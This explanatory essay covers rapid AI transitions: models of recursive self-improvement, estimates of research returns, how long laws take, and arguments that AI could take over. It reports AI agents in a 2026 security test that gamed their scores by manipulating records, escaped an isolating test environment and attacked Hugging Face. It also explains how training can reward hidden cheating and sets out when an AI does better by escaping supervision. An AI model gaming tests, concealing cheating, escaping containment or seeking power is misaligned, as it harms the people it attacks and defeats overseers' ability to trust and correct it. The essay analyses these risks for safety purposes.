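# Whether humanity would survive a rapid AI transition, and what public recognition could change

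## What is being judged: survival, speed and recognition

An intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration of AI progress caused by AI systems doing the research that improves AI. For most of the field's history, people designed the training methods, ran the experiments and chose what to try next. If AI systems do enough of this work well enough, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Engineers call this recursive self-improvement. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) describes it as AI systems designing, training and deploying more capable successors. Training a model takes roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as running one, according to Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, so a company that had trained one automated researcher could run many copies at once, which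 would also speed up progress.

In a rapid transition, AI that assists people gives way to AI that far exceeds them (often called superintelligence) within months or a few years. An intelligence explosion could cause this, but it could also stop before AI gets that far. A large increase in money and chips might in principle also cause a rapid transition, with people still doing the research.

Some researchers think humanity would fare badly in a rapid AI transition without broad recognition, meaning that the public, officials and AI developers largely accept that the transition is under way and that it is dangerous. The strong form of this claim is that humanity's odds of surviving an intelligence explosion are poor without such recognition. Under this claim, recognition is necessary for good odds, but it may not be enough.

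Paul Christiano comes close to this position. He founded the Alignment Research Center, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and helped to invent the training technique that made modern chatbots possible. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as thinking it "quite likely" that developers would lose control of their systems at some point in a rapid explosion. Christiano also doubts that present methods of risk assessment and governance are mature enough for people to notice problems and respond. But a few companies could do part of what he asks for, such as better security against theft of the models, without any public alarm. He has also not always leaned this way on speed. In March 2025, Hastings-Woodhouse cited him for the view that a slow ramp-up, with time for people to intervene, was more likely.

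### Good's argument of 1965

Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked on German codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, described a rapid AI transition in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, an "intelligence explosion" would follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers tend to leave out this condition, as Barrat notes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. They also leave out the paper's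 first sentence, in which Good said that human survival depends on building such a machine early. By 1998 Good had changed his mind. In a biographical note, he suspected that "survival" should be replaced with "extinction", because international competition would keep people from preventing a takeover by machines.

Good's reasoning shows how a loop could start, but not how fast it would run, since each improvement might be harder to find than the one before. Good also misjudged the timing, thinking it more likely than not that somebody would build the machine within the twentieth century. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that after sixty years no system has demonstrated sustained, open-ended, autonomous self-improvement, and that the explosion remains a theoretical possibility.

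That objection dates from December 2025, before the surge of AI results in mathematics in October 2026. Christiano ranked that surge above the field's advances of the previous decade, and he asks what would follow if the same thing happened in machine learning. According to BetaKit, he also concedes that machine learning is messier than mathematics and more constrained by shortages of computing power. The results in mathematics therefore don't refute the sceptics, but they do make sixty uneventful years a weaker guide to the next few.

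### Alignment, by way of an example

Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) argued in *Intelligence Explosion* that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would benefit humanity enormously. Which outcome occurs depends in large part on alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers and users intend.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the computer security skills of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. The testers wanted to measure skill, but the score they used was only a stand-in for it. Christiano said the agents cheated to get a good score by manipulating records and attacking Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, as Infobae reported in *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). About 700 agents took part in the breach after escaping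 a test environment that should have isolated them, according to Khaleej Times' *'Gambling with our lives': Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon quits over AI fears* (2026).

*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Wiblin, 2026) summarises Christiano's explanation that current training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. This explanation doesn't require the agents to have hated anyone. Penalising cheating, the obvious remedy, sometimes works and sometimes teaches models to cheat more cleverly. People can penalise only the cheating they detect, so training can favour concealment as well as honesty, and the two may look alike from the outside for some time. Mistaking concealment for honesty usually does little harm with a chatbot, but it might do a lot with systems that carry out most of a company's research and outthink the people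 checking them.

### Four outcomes that people run together

People who discuss AI risk often say "doom" or "catastrophe" and leave their listeners to guess which of these they have in mind.

| Outcome | Are people alive? | Who decides what happens? | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | No | No human being | No |
| AI takeover | Perhaps | AI systems pursuing their own goals | No; they can no longer stop the systems |
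| Permanent loss of influence without violence | Yes, possibly in comfort | AI systems to which people handed the decisions | No |
| Recoverable disaster | Some or most | People, perhaps after an interruption | Yes, at a cost |

Christiano pictures a takeover in which AI systems control Earth as humans do today, and anyone who tried to stop them, including the American president, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during the takeover or shortly afterwards. Even if nobody died, he would consider the outcome terrible because it would end human self-determination.

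Extinction is narrower and harder to argue for. It means the death of every human being, so a catastrophe that killed billions but left survivors would not count. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that populations are scattered and depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees. Anyone who predicts extinction must therefore explain how the harm would reach the survivors, and explaining how governments or power grids would fail is not enough. They also distinguish irreversible collapse, which the table omits, where people survive but can never rebuild enough of a civilisation to have much of a future.

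The outcome in the third row could happen without any AI system disobeying. People and institutions could hand over one decision after another because the AI system does each job better, and every handover could be sensible. People might then still hold formal authority but have lost the practical means of using it. Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned of something like this in November 2026 when he wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, a remark that appears in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Delegation alone is not the disaster, and Sienicki and Sienicki reserve the term "permanent disempowerment" for cases where no realistic way of taking the decisions back remains. That is difficult to establish, because a failure to recover by some date does not prove that recovery is impossible. They still insist on counting this route separately,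 because an estimate that covers only outcomes following a sudden catastrophe leaves out gradual disempowerment and so treats its probability as zero.

A further danger, takeover by whichever humans control superintelligence, falls outside the definition of AI takeover. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, lists it among the challenges that alignment would not settle. An AI system that does exactly what its user intends would not stop that user from seizing power.

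The strong claim is about survival, so under a strict reading only the first row of the table counts as failure. The usual arguments for alarm, including Christiano's, are mostly about the second row, and they need an extra step to support a conclusion about the first.

### Private worry, public concern, common knowledge

Recognition needs the same care. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and had earlier worked at OpenAI, said that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding phrases for the press, but that he hears "the same people express fear privately". This is one departing employee's account of conversations that outsiders can't check. If he is right, many people at the top of the industry are worried, which fits a familiar situation in which many people hold a belief but few of them know how many others share it.

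Widespread public concern is a different condition from broad recognition. Many people say that AI worries them, and politicians can see it, but these people may be worried about jobs or fraud and have no view on whether AI systems are about to take over AI research.

Common knowledge is a stronger condition, in which everyone knows a thing, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. It matters wherever people will act only if others act too. Suppose the heads of two AI companies would each accept a slowdown, meaning a deliberate reduction in the pace of the most advanced development, as long as the other did the same. Each is privately afraid but thinks the other is reckless, so both race. A mutual friend then tells the first that the second is also afraid. The first still can't tell whether the second knows about *her* fear, and if he doesn't, he will expect her to race and will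 keep racing himself. A joint public statement would remove the uncertainty at every level at once. Coxon's account of Anthropic fits this pattern at least partly. He said its leaders understand the stakes and press on because they believe that no one else will act responsibly.

Common knowledge of the danger would not make promises reliable. A company can agree that the race is dangerous and quietly continue it. This is why there is interest in verification, which lets each party to an agreement check that the others are keeping it.

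### The sum

Two quantities carry most of the argument. Risk without a response is the probability of catastrophe if developers go as fast as they can and society does nothing special. Risk with a response is the probability of catastrophe if society recognises the danger in time and acts effectively. Then:

total risk = (risk without a response × chance of no effective response) + (risk with a response × chance of an effective response)

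Every term assumes that a rapid transition happens, so someone who doubts that it will should multiply the total by the chance that it does. Every term must also use the same definition of "catastrophe" and the same span of years. Combining a figure for takeover with a figure for extinction, for example, would make the total meaningless.

Write $R_0$ for the risk without a response, $R_1$ for the risk with one, and $q$ for the chance of an effective response. The sum is

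$$R = R_0(1-q) + R_1 q = R_0 - q\,(R_0 - R_1).$$

The second version is more useful because it isolates the value of a response. The numbers here are invented only to keep the arithmetic easy. If $R_0$ is 40%, $R_1$ is 10% and $q$ is 20%, the total is 34%. If greater awareness raised $q$ to 50%, the total would fall to 25%.

The strong claim requires $R_0$ to be high, $R_1$ to be considerably lower, and $q$ to be small unless recognition is broad. It isn't always clear which of these quantities published probabilities of such outcomes measure. An optimist can deny that $R_0$ is high, while a pessimist can argue that $R_1$ is nearly as high as $R_0$, in which case recognition changes little. Someone who accepts both risk estimates can still question whether recognition must be broad, because a few dozen executives and officials might do what is necessary without wider public attention.

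Comparing $R_0$ with $R_1$ can mislead. Societies would find it easiest to respond in time to a fairly slow transition with obvious dangers, and such a transition might well be safer anyway. The risk with a response would then look low partly for reasons unrelated to the response. The claim requires a comparison between responding and not responding to the same transition. The sum also treats a botched response as no response, which understates the risk if the botched response is, say, a panicked race between governments.

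For a response to be effective, the signs must be visible, people must come to share the recognition, they must choose an action that helps, and they must finish in time. If the probability of each condition assumes that the earlier ones hold, $q$ is the product of the four probabilities. If each is 80%, which is again an invented figure, $q$ is about 41%, so someone who is fairly hopeful about every step can still think the response is more likely to fail than succeed.

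Any of the four could fail. Hastings-Woodhouse warned that AI companies could cross the threshold of self-improvement without realising it, and Christiano expects that people will soon find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow. Even visible signs may not persuade people. Many hopes rest on a warning shot, a harmful or alarming AI incident, short of catastrophe, that could change what people believe and do. Coxon called the Hugging Face attack a warning shot. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, compares present-day developers to alchemists who watch their colleagues go mad and don't know that mercury is the cause. People in that position can be frightened and still not know what to stop doing. As for the choice of action, Christiano himself worries that if a company built a very powerful system and then held it back, the system might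 leak or be stolen.

Speed most directly threatens the time people have to make decisions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a hypothetical past century in which events happened ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. In a real transition, the technology would speed up, but human thought and parliamentary calendars mostly would not. This is a reason to raise awareness beforehand, so that people have less to learn when they have to decide. Waiting for proof is risky because an incident clear enough to convince nearly everyone is likely to involve very capable systems and so to come late. By then, a slowdown that takes a year to negotiate may no longer help.

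## How fast the transition could go, and how long institutions take to respond

Whether a year of negotiation is too long depends on how much each improvement in AI software speeds up the next one. Economists have a formula for research done by people across a whole economy, and it needs only one change to cover AI systems that do the research themselves.

### A model of the feedback loop

Let $S$ be the level of AI software, meaning how much research a fixed stock of chips can do. Let $C$ be all the research effort that has gone into improving the software so far. Suppose that, in suitable units,

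$$S = C^r.$$

Researchers call the exponent $r$ the returns to research effort. If $r$ is 1, doubling the total effort doubles the level of the software. If $r$ is 2, doubling the total effort quadruples the level. A low $r$ means researchers find the easy improvements first and then have to work much harder for the rest.

While people do the research, $C$ grows about as fast as companies can hire. Once AI systems do all of it, better software gets more research out of the same chips, so $C$ grows in proportion to $S$:

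$$\frac{dC}{dt} = aS,$$

where $a$ is a constant. For $S$ to double, $C$ has to grow by a factor of $2^{1/r}$. Each doubling therefore takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much research as the one before, but the AI systems get through research twice as fast. The time it takes, compared with the previous doubling, is

$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{(1-r)/r}.$$

When $r$ is above 1, this number is below 1 and each doubling takes less time than the last. The doublings keep a constant pace when $r$ is exactly 1 and slow down when $r$ is below 1.

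Suppose the software's first doubling takes three months. Ten doublings would make it about a thousand times better. At $r = 1.5$, each doubling takes 79% as long as the one before, so all ten take about 13 months and the last takes 11 days. At $r = 0.7$, each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, so all ten take about 13 years. If the first doubling took six months instead, all of these times would double.

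People living through the early months might not be able to tell which case they were in. After six months, the software would be about five times better at $r = 1.5$ and a little over three times better at $r = 0.7$, and nobody measures software progress well enough to be sure of telling the two apart. Early progress can be fast even when $r$ is below 1. At $r = 0.7$, the first three doublings would take just over a year.

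At $r = 1.5$ the formula also absurdly implies that infinitely many doublings fit into 14.5 months. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, isn't sure that anyone who works with such models believes this will happen. Something will stop the process first, and the important question is how much the software improves before then.

### Estimates of r, and why they are weak

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) gives the most prominent recent estimates of $r$, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9 for three branches of AI. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind modern AI; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The 90% interval runs from about 1.1 to 3.2 for language models, but starts at 0.7 for computer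 vision and 0.4 for reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error). The data for those two branches are therefore compatible with a loop that dies out.

These figures come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They counted published papers to track research effort and compared the count with how quickly software had improved. A count of language papers misses relevant work in other fields, such as the computer vision research that contributed much to residual connections, a design technique used in language models. Ho and Whitfill think such omissions may make $r$ look too low. Chan and colleagues point to a bias in the opposite direction. Computing power grew very quickly in the same years, and some software ideas work well only at large scale, so this growth may account for part of the apparent software progress.

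Ho and Whitfill also estimated $r$ from OpenAI's growth after late 2022. Its spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year, its staff about 2.3-fold, and the efficiency of training about threefold. If computing power accounts for two thirds of the research effort, total effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. Threefold progress for a 3.2-fold increase in effort puts $r$ just under 1.

Chan and colleagues use the estimates to project a timetable. Their model has two exponents instead of one. $\lambda$ measures how much more gets done when more researchers work at once, and $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Then $r = \lambda/\beta$, and the simple model above is the case where $\lambda$ is 1. Averaging across the three branches gives $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$, so each doubling takes 76% ($2^{-0.39}$) as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time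 of 4.5 months, roughly the present pace, they find that AI progress becomes ten times faster within about 17 months. AI would then advance as far in five weeks as it now does in a year.

The $\lambda$ of 1.40 is strange, however, because it means that doubling the number of researchers would *more* than double their output, even though people working in parallel usually duplicate some of each other's work. Ord gives 1 as the maximum for $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is 1 and the ratio stays the same, the 17 months become about 23. This hardly changes the practical conclusion, but it shows how much a precise-sounding number depends on a choice the data do little to settle.

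### Chips, experiments and training runs

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and companies can't copy chips the way they can copy software. If computing power accounts for two thirds of research effort and the stock of chips stays fixed, only the remaining third grows with the AI workforce. Ho and Whitfill calculate that this cuts $r$ to a third of its value, which puts all their estimates below 1. The highest falls from 1.9 to 0.63. In the worked example, ten doublings would then take more than 27 years.

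That calculation assumes that extra labour can always make up for some of the missing computing power. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* discusses a formula under which it can do so only up to a point. If $L$ is the amount of research labour and $K$ the amount of computing power, both set to 1 today, and each has equal weight, the pace of progress is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}.$$

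When $\rho$ is negative, a shortage of one input can limit the pace. With $\rho = -0.2$ and unlimited labour, the labour term falls to zero and the pace levels off at $2^5$, or 32 times today's.

Even approaching that limit would take a huge workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could do the work of between 2 million and 200 million researchers once AI systems match human experts at today's running costs. They divide the text the chips can generate in a day by the text a model generates when doing a day's worth of research. The leading companies employ thousands of people. Under the formula, a thousandfold increase in researchers would make progress about ten times faster.

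This kind of bottleneck would prevent a runaway explosion but still allow a very fast burst. At ten times the normal pace, society would have five weeks to absorb a year's worth of progress. The burst would fade as ideas became harder to find and the companies waited for more chips, but by then AI might already be far more capable than people.

To estimate how well labour can replace computing power, Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone cannot cause an intelligence explosion if experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs. It isn't clear that they must, since companies already predict the results of large runs from small ones, at least for some purposes,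 and AI researchers might find better ways of doing it. But small experiments can be misleading about what works at full scale.

Training time is a separate limit. Training a leading model can take three months or more, but at $r = 1.5$ the tenth doubling would take 11 days. If every doubling needed a new three-month training run, ten doublings would take 30 months instead of 13. Ord calls the time each trip round the loop takes the generation time, and shows that growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. He also describes growth that is faster than exponential but always stays finite, which the usual formula leaves out.

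A company might shorten the time between model generations by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training, or by making training itself more efficient. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds both plausible, and concludes that AI systems able to do all the research could produce dramatically better ones within months, even with no new chips. Nobody has tested either method near the necessary scale.

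### Forecasts of a fast transition

Models of the loop also need a starting date. Lermen (2026) reports that Clark gave a 60% probability to AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028, and that Pachocki predicted a fully automated research system by 2028. Chan and colleagues extend a recent trend in the length of tasks AI systems can complete, and find that by mid-2028 the systems could do research projects that take people months. They call this extrapolation tentative.

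The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, asks when the leading company would rather fire all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. Its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) moved its forecasts slightly earlier. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites another update the group published in November, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Most of these forecasters work at AI companies or have warned about AI for years, so they are not a random sample of people who know the subject, though that doesn't make them wrong.

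Some economists have widened the loop to include the rest of the economy. In the model in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), progress in one field helps research in others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation where AI did all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors, growth went to infinity within six years. Tasks that resist automation didn't change this result as long as automation elsewhere advanced fast enough. Including hardware and investment makes the model more realistic than one with software alone. But the result also depends on factories and laboratories keeping up, and the six-year figure is calibrated to recent trends, which may not last.

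In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse say they think AI is likely to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. They write that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast as human cognitive labour. AI labour is still small compared with human labour, so its growth barely affects the total. Once it rivals human labour, the total will start to grow at roughly the AI rate.

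This argument requires only that AI labour grow quickly, whether through an intelligence explosion in the strict sense or for another reason, such as more chips. Its weak point is the step from cognitive labour to technology. Mathematics and computer science could speed up enormously, but a drug trial still has to wait for patients to get better or worse. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that fields with slow or expensive experiments would speed up less. A century's progress in a decade would therefore be very uneven, and some technologies people might need for protection, such as vaccines, could arrive late.

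### Reasons to expect something slower

Chan and colleagues concede that the loop is not yet strong enough to start an explosion, relying on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). That paper breaks the loop into links. One link might be how much a better model speeds up the search for better algorithms, and another how much those algorithms improve the next model. The loop's overall strength depends on the product of the links, so one weak link can hold it back. By the paper's rough calculation, such loops can't currently keep progress accelerating without more people, more chips or other outside help, although they seem to be getting stronger.

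Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow abilities from broad ones. An AI system could become very good at the measurable tasks of AI research but improve little at anything else. This would weaken the case for a rapid transition even if the research loop ran very fast, since the transition requires AI that far exceeds people across a broad range of abilities.

Two people who helped write the paper work at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In a note on its website (METR, 2026), they describe the calculation as very loose and a first draft. They list several things that could make an acceleration fade, but they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The result describes conditions in 2026 and doesn't predict what will happen after that. Companies also report a steep rise this year in how much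 of their research AI carries out.

AI systems have had modest results in direct tests of their ability to do research. METR used a public contest in which people compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 successive improvements made the training 33 times faster, with each further 1% taking roughly 16 hours of human work. The two contributors METR interviewed had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. METR then gave six AI models the already highly optimised program and up to $10,000 each, and they made only small contributions.

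A possible explanation is that AI systems are good at the easier improvements. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps with an apple harvest, and note that several experts think such agents are picking only the low-hanging fruit. If the experts are right, the first gains from automation will be quick and easy and will make the loop look stronger than it is. How long these gains last depends on how fast AI agents become able to make harder improvements.

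In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues tested more open-ended work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and newer models have come out since. The result still matters because, to automate its research, a company needs both working code and judgment about which questions are worth asking and which answers hold up. Chan and colleagues cite a more encouraging case, in which a paper written by an automated system passed peer review at a workshop, though they add that workshops can have laxer standards than the main conferences.

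In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea of a sudden transition and compare AI to electricity and the internet. They argue that after a method is invented, it takes decades for others to build products with it and for organisations to change how they work enough to benefit much. Electricity hardly showed in productivity figures for almost 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first power station, partly because factory owners had to rearrange their factories to benefit from it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to adopt AI even more slowly where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

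Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is a strong reply to the idea of a century's progress in a decade, because most of that progress would have to pass through hospitals, factories and regulators. It is weaker against a feedback loop inside an AI company, which invents the tools and uses them itself, so no outside customer has to change anything. If they are right that the wider world would change slowly but wrong about AI companies, AI systems could become far more capable than people while most workplaces looked much the same, which would make the advance harder for the public to notice.

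### How long laws and treaties take

Institutions can respond only as fast as their procedures allow. The dates below run from the first formal proposal of each law or treaty to the day it came, or will come, into force.

| Response | Proposed | In force | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, on transparency by leading AI companies | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 |
| New York's RAISE Act, on AI safety | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 |
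| European Union's AI Act | April 2021 | August 2024 | 39 |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, on nuclear tests | April 1954 | October 1963 | 114 |

These figures slightly understate how long institutions take to respond. California's rises from 12 months to 23 if the count starts in February 2024, with the introduction of an earlier, stricter bill that the governor vetoed. Many duties under the European law start to apply well after the law came into force. The figures also leave out the time it takes to recognise a problem before anyone proposes a law about it. New York's date comes from Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

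If a legislature took up a bill on the day the loop started, and the bill took as long as SB 53 did to take effect, the software would by then be about eight times better at $r = 0.7$ and about 190 times better at $r = 1.5$. In the 39 months that the European law took, the software would become about 50 times better even at $r = 0.7$.

The same dates show how early people would have to act. If a response takes $L$ months and its window is $W$ months long, people have to propose it no later than $W - L$ months after the loop starts. If $W - L$ is negative, they have to propose it before the loop starts.

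| Window | 12-month law | 39-month law | 114-month treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 months (ten doublings at $r = 1.5$) | 1 month after the start | 26 months before | 101 months before |
| 17 months (Chan and colleagues) | 5 months after | 22 months before | 97 months before |
| 30 months (ten doublings at $r = 1$) | 18 months after | 9 months before | 84 months before |
| 6 years (Davidson and colleagues) | 60 months after | 33 months after | 42 months before |
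| 13 years (ten doublings at $r = 0.7$) | 12 years after | 10 years after | nearly 4 years after |

The windows don't all end at the same kind of event. Chan and colleagues' window ends when progress is ten times faster, and the simulated six-year window ends when growth becomes infinite. We also don't know whether a response stops being useful after ten doublings. It could stop being useful after four, which would make every deadline earlier.

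With those reservations, if the response is a major new law, recognition has to come before the explosion starts when the window is shorter than about three years. That limit is about a year for a quick law and close to a decade for a treaty that nobody has begun to negotiate. If $r$ is around 0.7, recognition can wait until the loop is running, because governments would have years to watch it and could correct their early mistakes. Between these cases, much depends on how long people take to agree on what they are seeing. If the window is 17 months and a law takes 12, only five months remain for noticing, arguing and drafting.

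A fair objection is that none of these institutions was in a hurry. The Partial Test Ban Treaty took nine and a half years from Indian prime minister Jawaharlal Nehru's first call for a halt to nuclear tests. But the final negotiations, held in Moscow nine months after the Cuban Missile Crisis had frightened both sides, took less than two weeks, and the treaty was in force within three months. The negotiators could move so fast because diplomats had been working on a test ban for years, and because they left out underground tests, for which the two sides couldn't agree on inspections. A fright can therefore greatly shorten the last stage, provided somebody has done the earlier work and the parties will settle for less than they first wanted.

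Some delays remain even when institutions hurry. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that during the Covid pandemic, the American drug regulator held a key meeting on emergency use of the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. One possible reason was a rule requiring at least 15 days' notice of such meetings. If AI progressed at ten times its normal pace, a month's delay would allow as much progress as ten months do normally.

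Chan and colleagues conclude that governments should prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in. They want governments to start by learning what happens inside AI companies, because these companies use their best systems internally before anyone else does. Companies would report how much of their research AI does, how fast their algorithms improve, and how they divide spending among people, experiments and AI labour. The spending figures would also help to settle the value of $r$. Independent inspectors might work inside some companies, as they do at American nuclear plants.

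The paper next recommends finding ways to slow or limit automated research. A rule could cap how much a company's systems may improve in a given period, or a government could arrange with data centres to pause particular kinds of work. Countries could fund ways to verify one another's compliance before they reach an agreement. The paper also recommends emergency plans, better defences against misuse, and safeguards against governments abusing AI. It warns that a government could misuse the power to slow research by holding back every company except one it favours.

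Standby powers shorten $L$ when it matters. A legislature that has already passed a law with a trigger can act in weeks instead of years. But to pass that law in advance, enough of its members have to take the danger seriously while the evidence is incomplete. Less formal responses are quicker. The head of a company can stop a training run in a day, though a rival may not do the same.

A bill taken up in December 2026 would take effect around December 2027 on California's timetable, October 2028 on New York's and March 2030 on the European Union's. The California date falls at the end of the year in which the AI Futures Project places the intelligence explosion. The European date is more than a year after the point by which Clark thinks AI will more likely than not be doing AI research without people.

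## How likely an AI takeover is if nothing is done to prevent it

Laws that arrive late matter only if a fast transition would go badly without them. The usual argument that it would go badly has four premises. First, training rewards measured success. Second, AI systems can learn to pursue the measure instead of what people meant by it. Third, a capable system with such a goal benefits from having power and not being stopped. Fourth, an intelligence explosion gives these systems the means to take power before anyone has fixed the flaw. The argument supports a high $R_0$, the risk without a response, only if all four premises are likely to be true together.

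### From a test score to a takeover

Developers can't write their intentions into a model, so they give it tasks, have the results graded, and train it to make highly graded behaviour more likely. The grader may be a person, another AI model, or a program that checks whether code passes its tests.

The grade usually matches the intention, but where they differ, training reinforces whatever gets the higher grade. Suppose honest work earns full marks 60% of the time, and a certain cheat would earn them 90% of the time if nobody noticed it. If graders catch the cheat with probability $d$ and give it nothing, it succeeds with probability $0.9(1-d)$, so training favours it when $d$ is below one third. If the task is impossible, honest work earns nothing, so any cheat that sometimes earns marks does better.

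A model trained this way might learn one narrow trick, or it might learn the broader goal of getting high scores wherever it can. Only the broader goal leads towards a takeover. A system has a goal, in this sense, if it keeps finding ways to bring about some result when circumstances change, whether or not it experiences anything.

An AI system can reach most goals more easily with more computing power, money and access, and nearly all goals are harder for it to reach once somebody has switched it off. Suppose a system gets a share $v$ of what it aims at while people supervise it, and would get all of it if it escaped their control. An attempt to escape works with probability $w$, and a failed attempt gets it nothing. The system then does better by trying to escape when $w$ is greater than $v$. If $v$ is 60%, a system with a 5% chance of escaping does better by cooperating, while one with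 the same goal and an 80% chance does better by trying to escape. Good behaviour by weak systems is therefore poor evidence of how strong ones would behave.

This calculation only applies to a system whose aims extend beyond its current task. A system whose aims end once it gets its score has no reason to take over the planet. The blogger thezvi, who largely accepts Christiano's argument, lists this among the ways an incident could end without a takeover. A system might also judge that going further is too risky, or people might notice the problem while they could still fix it.

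Faster AI progress makes it harder to notice problems in time. Detailed reports on what the agents did in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face were published about six and a half weeks after the attack began. At ten times today's pace, AI would make 15 months' worth of progress in that time.

### Yudkowsky and Soares

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the starkest version of the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares told Mounk, in *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, that developers grow AI more than they build it. An automatic process adjusts trillions of numbers, trillions of times, and people understand that process but not what it produces. Programmers can usually trace a fault in ordinary software to a particular line of code, but there was no such line to find when a chatbot threatened a reporter.

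On this view, a system's goals are by-products of the tuning, and far more of the possible goals differ from what people value than match it. The book compares this to evolution, which favoured ancestors who left many descendants but produced people who use contraception. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that if AI systems use the world's resources for their own ends and don't care about people, people tend to die as a side effect.

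Yudkowsky and Soares also think developers get only one real attempt. They can practise on systems too weak to take over, but their methods have to work the first time on a system that is strong enough, since nobody could correct it afterwards. In an August 2026 debate (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*), Yudkowsky said he expected aligning superintelligence to be beyond current human institutions. His opponent, Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the nonprofit Resolution and formerly of the UK's AI Security Institute, signalled strong disagreement.

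The claim that AI is grown is a better reason to be uncertain about a system's goals than to be confident that they are bad. The comparison with evolution is also loose, because developers can examine a model, retrain it and discard it, while evolution involved no inspection of brains or testing of corrections. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore also need to show that these advantages run out before the systems become dangerous, which they support mainly with the argument about a single attempt.

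### Christiano's "coin flip"

Christiano reaches a less certain conclusion by similar reasoning. He has discussed the idea for years, and in February 2023 he warned his audience that a talk on it, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, would be "a little bit on the crazier end". On 9 November 2026, he opened the first of three Hinton Lectures in Toronto by saying that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years.

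The first lecture was about why AI systems might try to take over. Christiano described an "escalating conflict" between developers and the systems they build, which could grow into attempts to end human control permanently. He called the available fixes promising but partial. In an October interview, BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”* (2026), he had said that reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training technique he helped invent, would "probably break down at some point".

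In the second lecture he asked whether a takeover attempt would succeed. He expects AI systems to have advantages in hacking, political persuasion, using drones and robots, and designing new weapons. If progress since 2018 is a guide, he said, in four years there could be billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything, BetaKit reported. He also said that on a test of freelance jobs that take people about ten hours, AI systems now complete around 40% acceptably, up from under 2% a year ago, according to Infobae.

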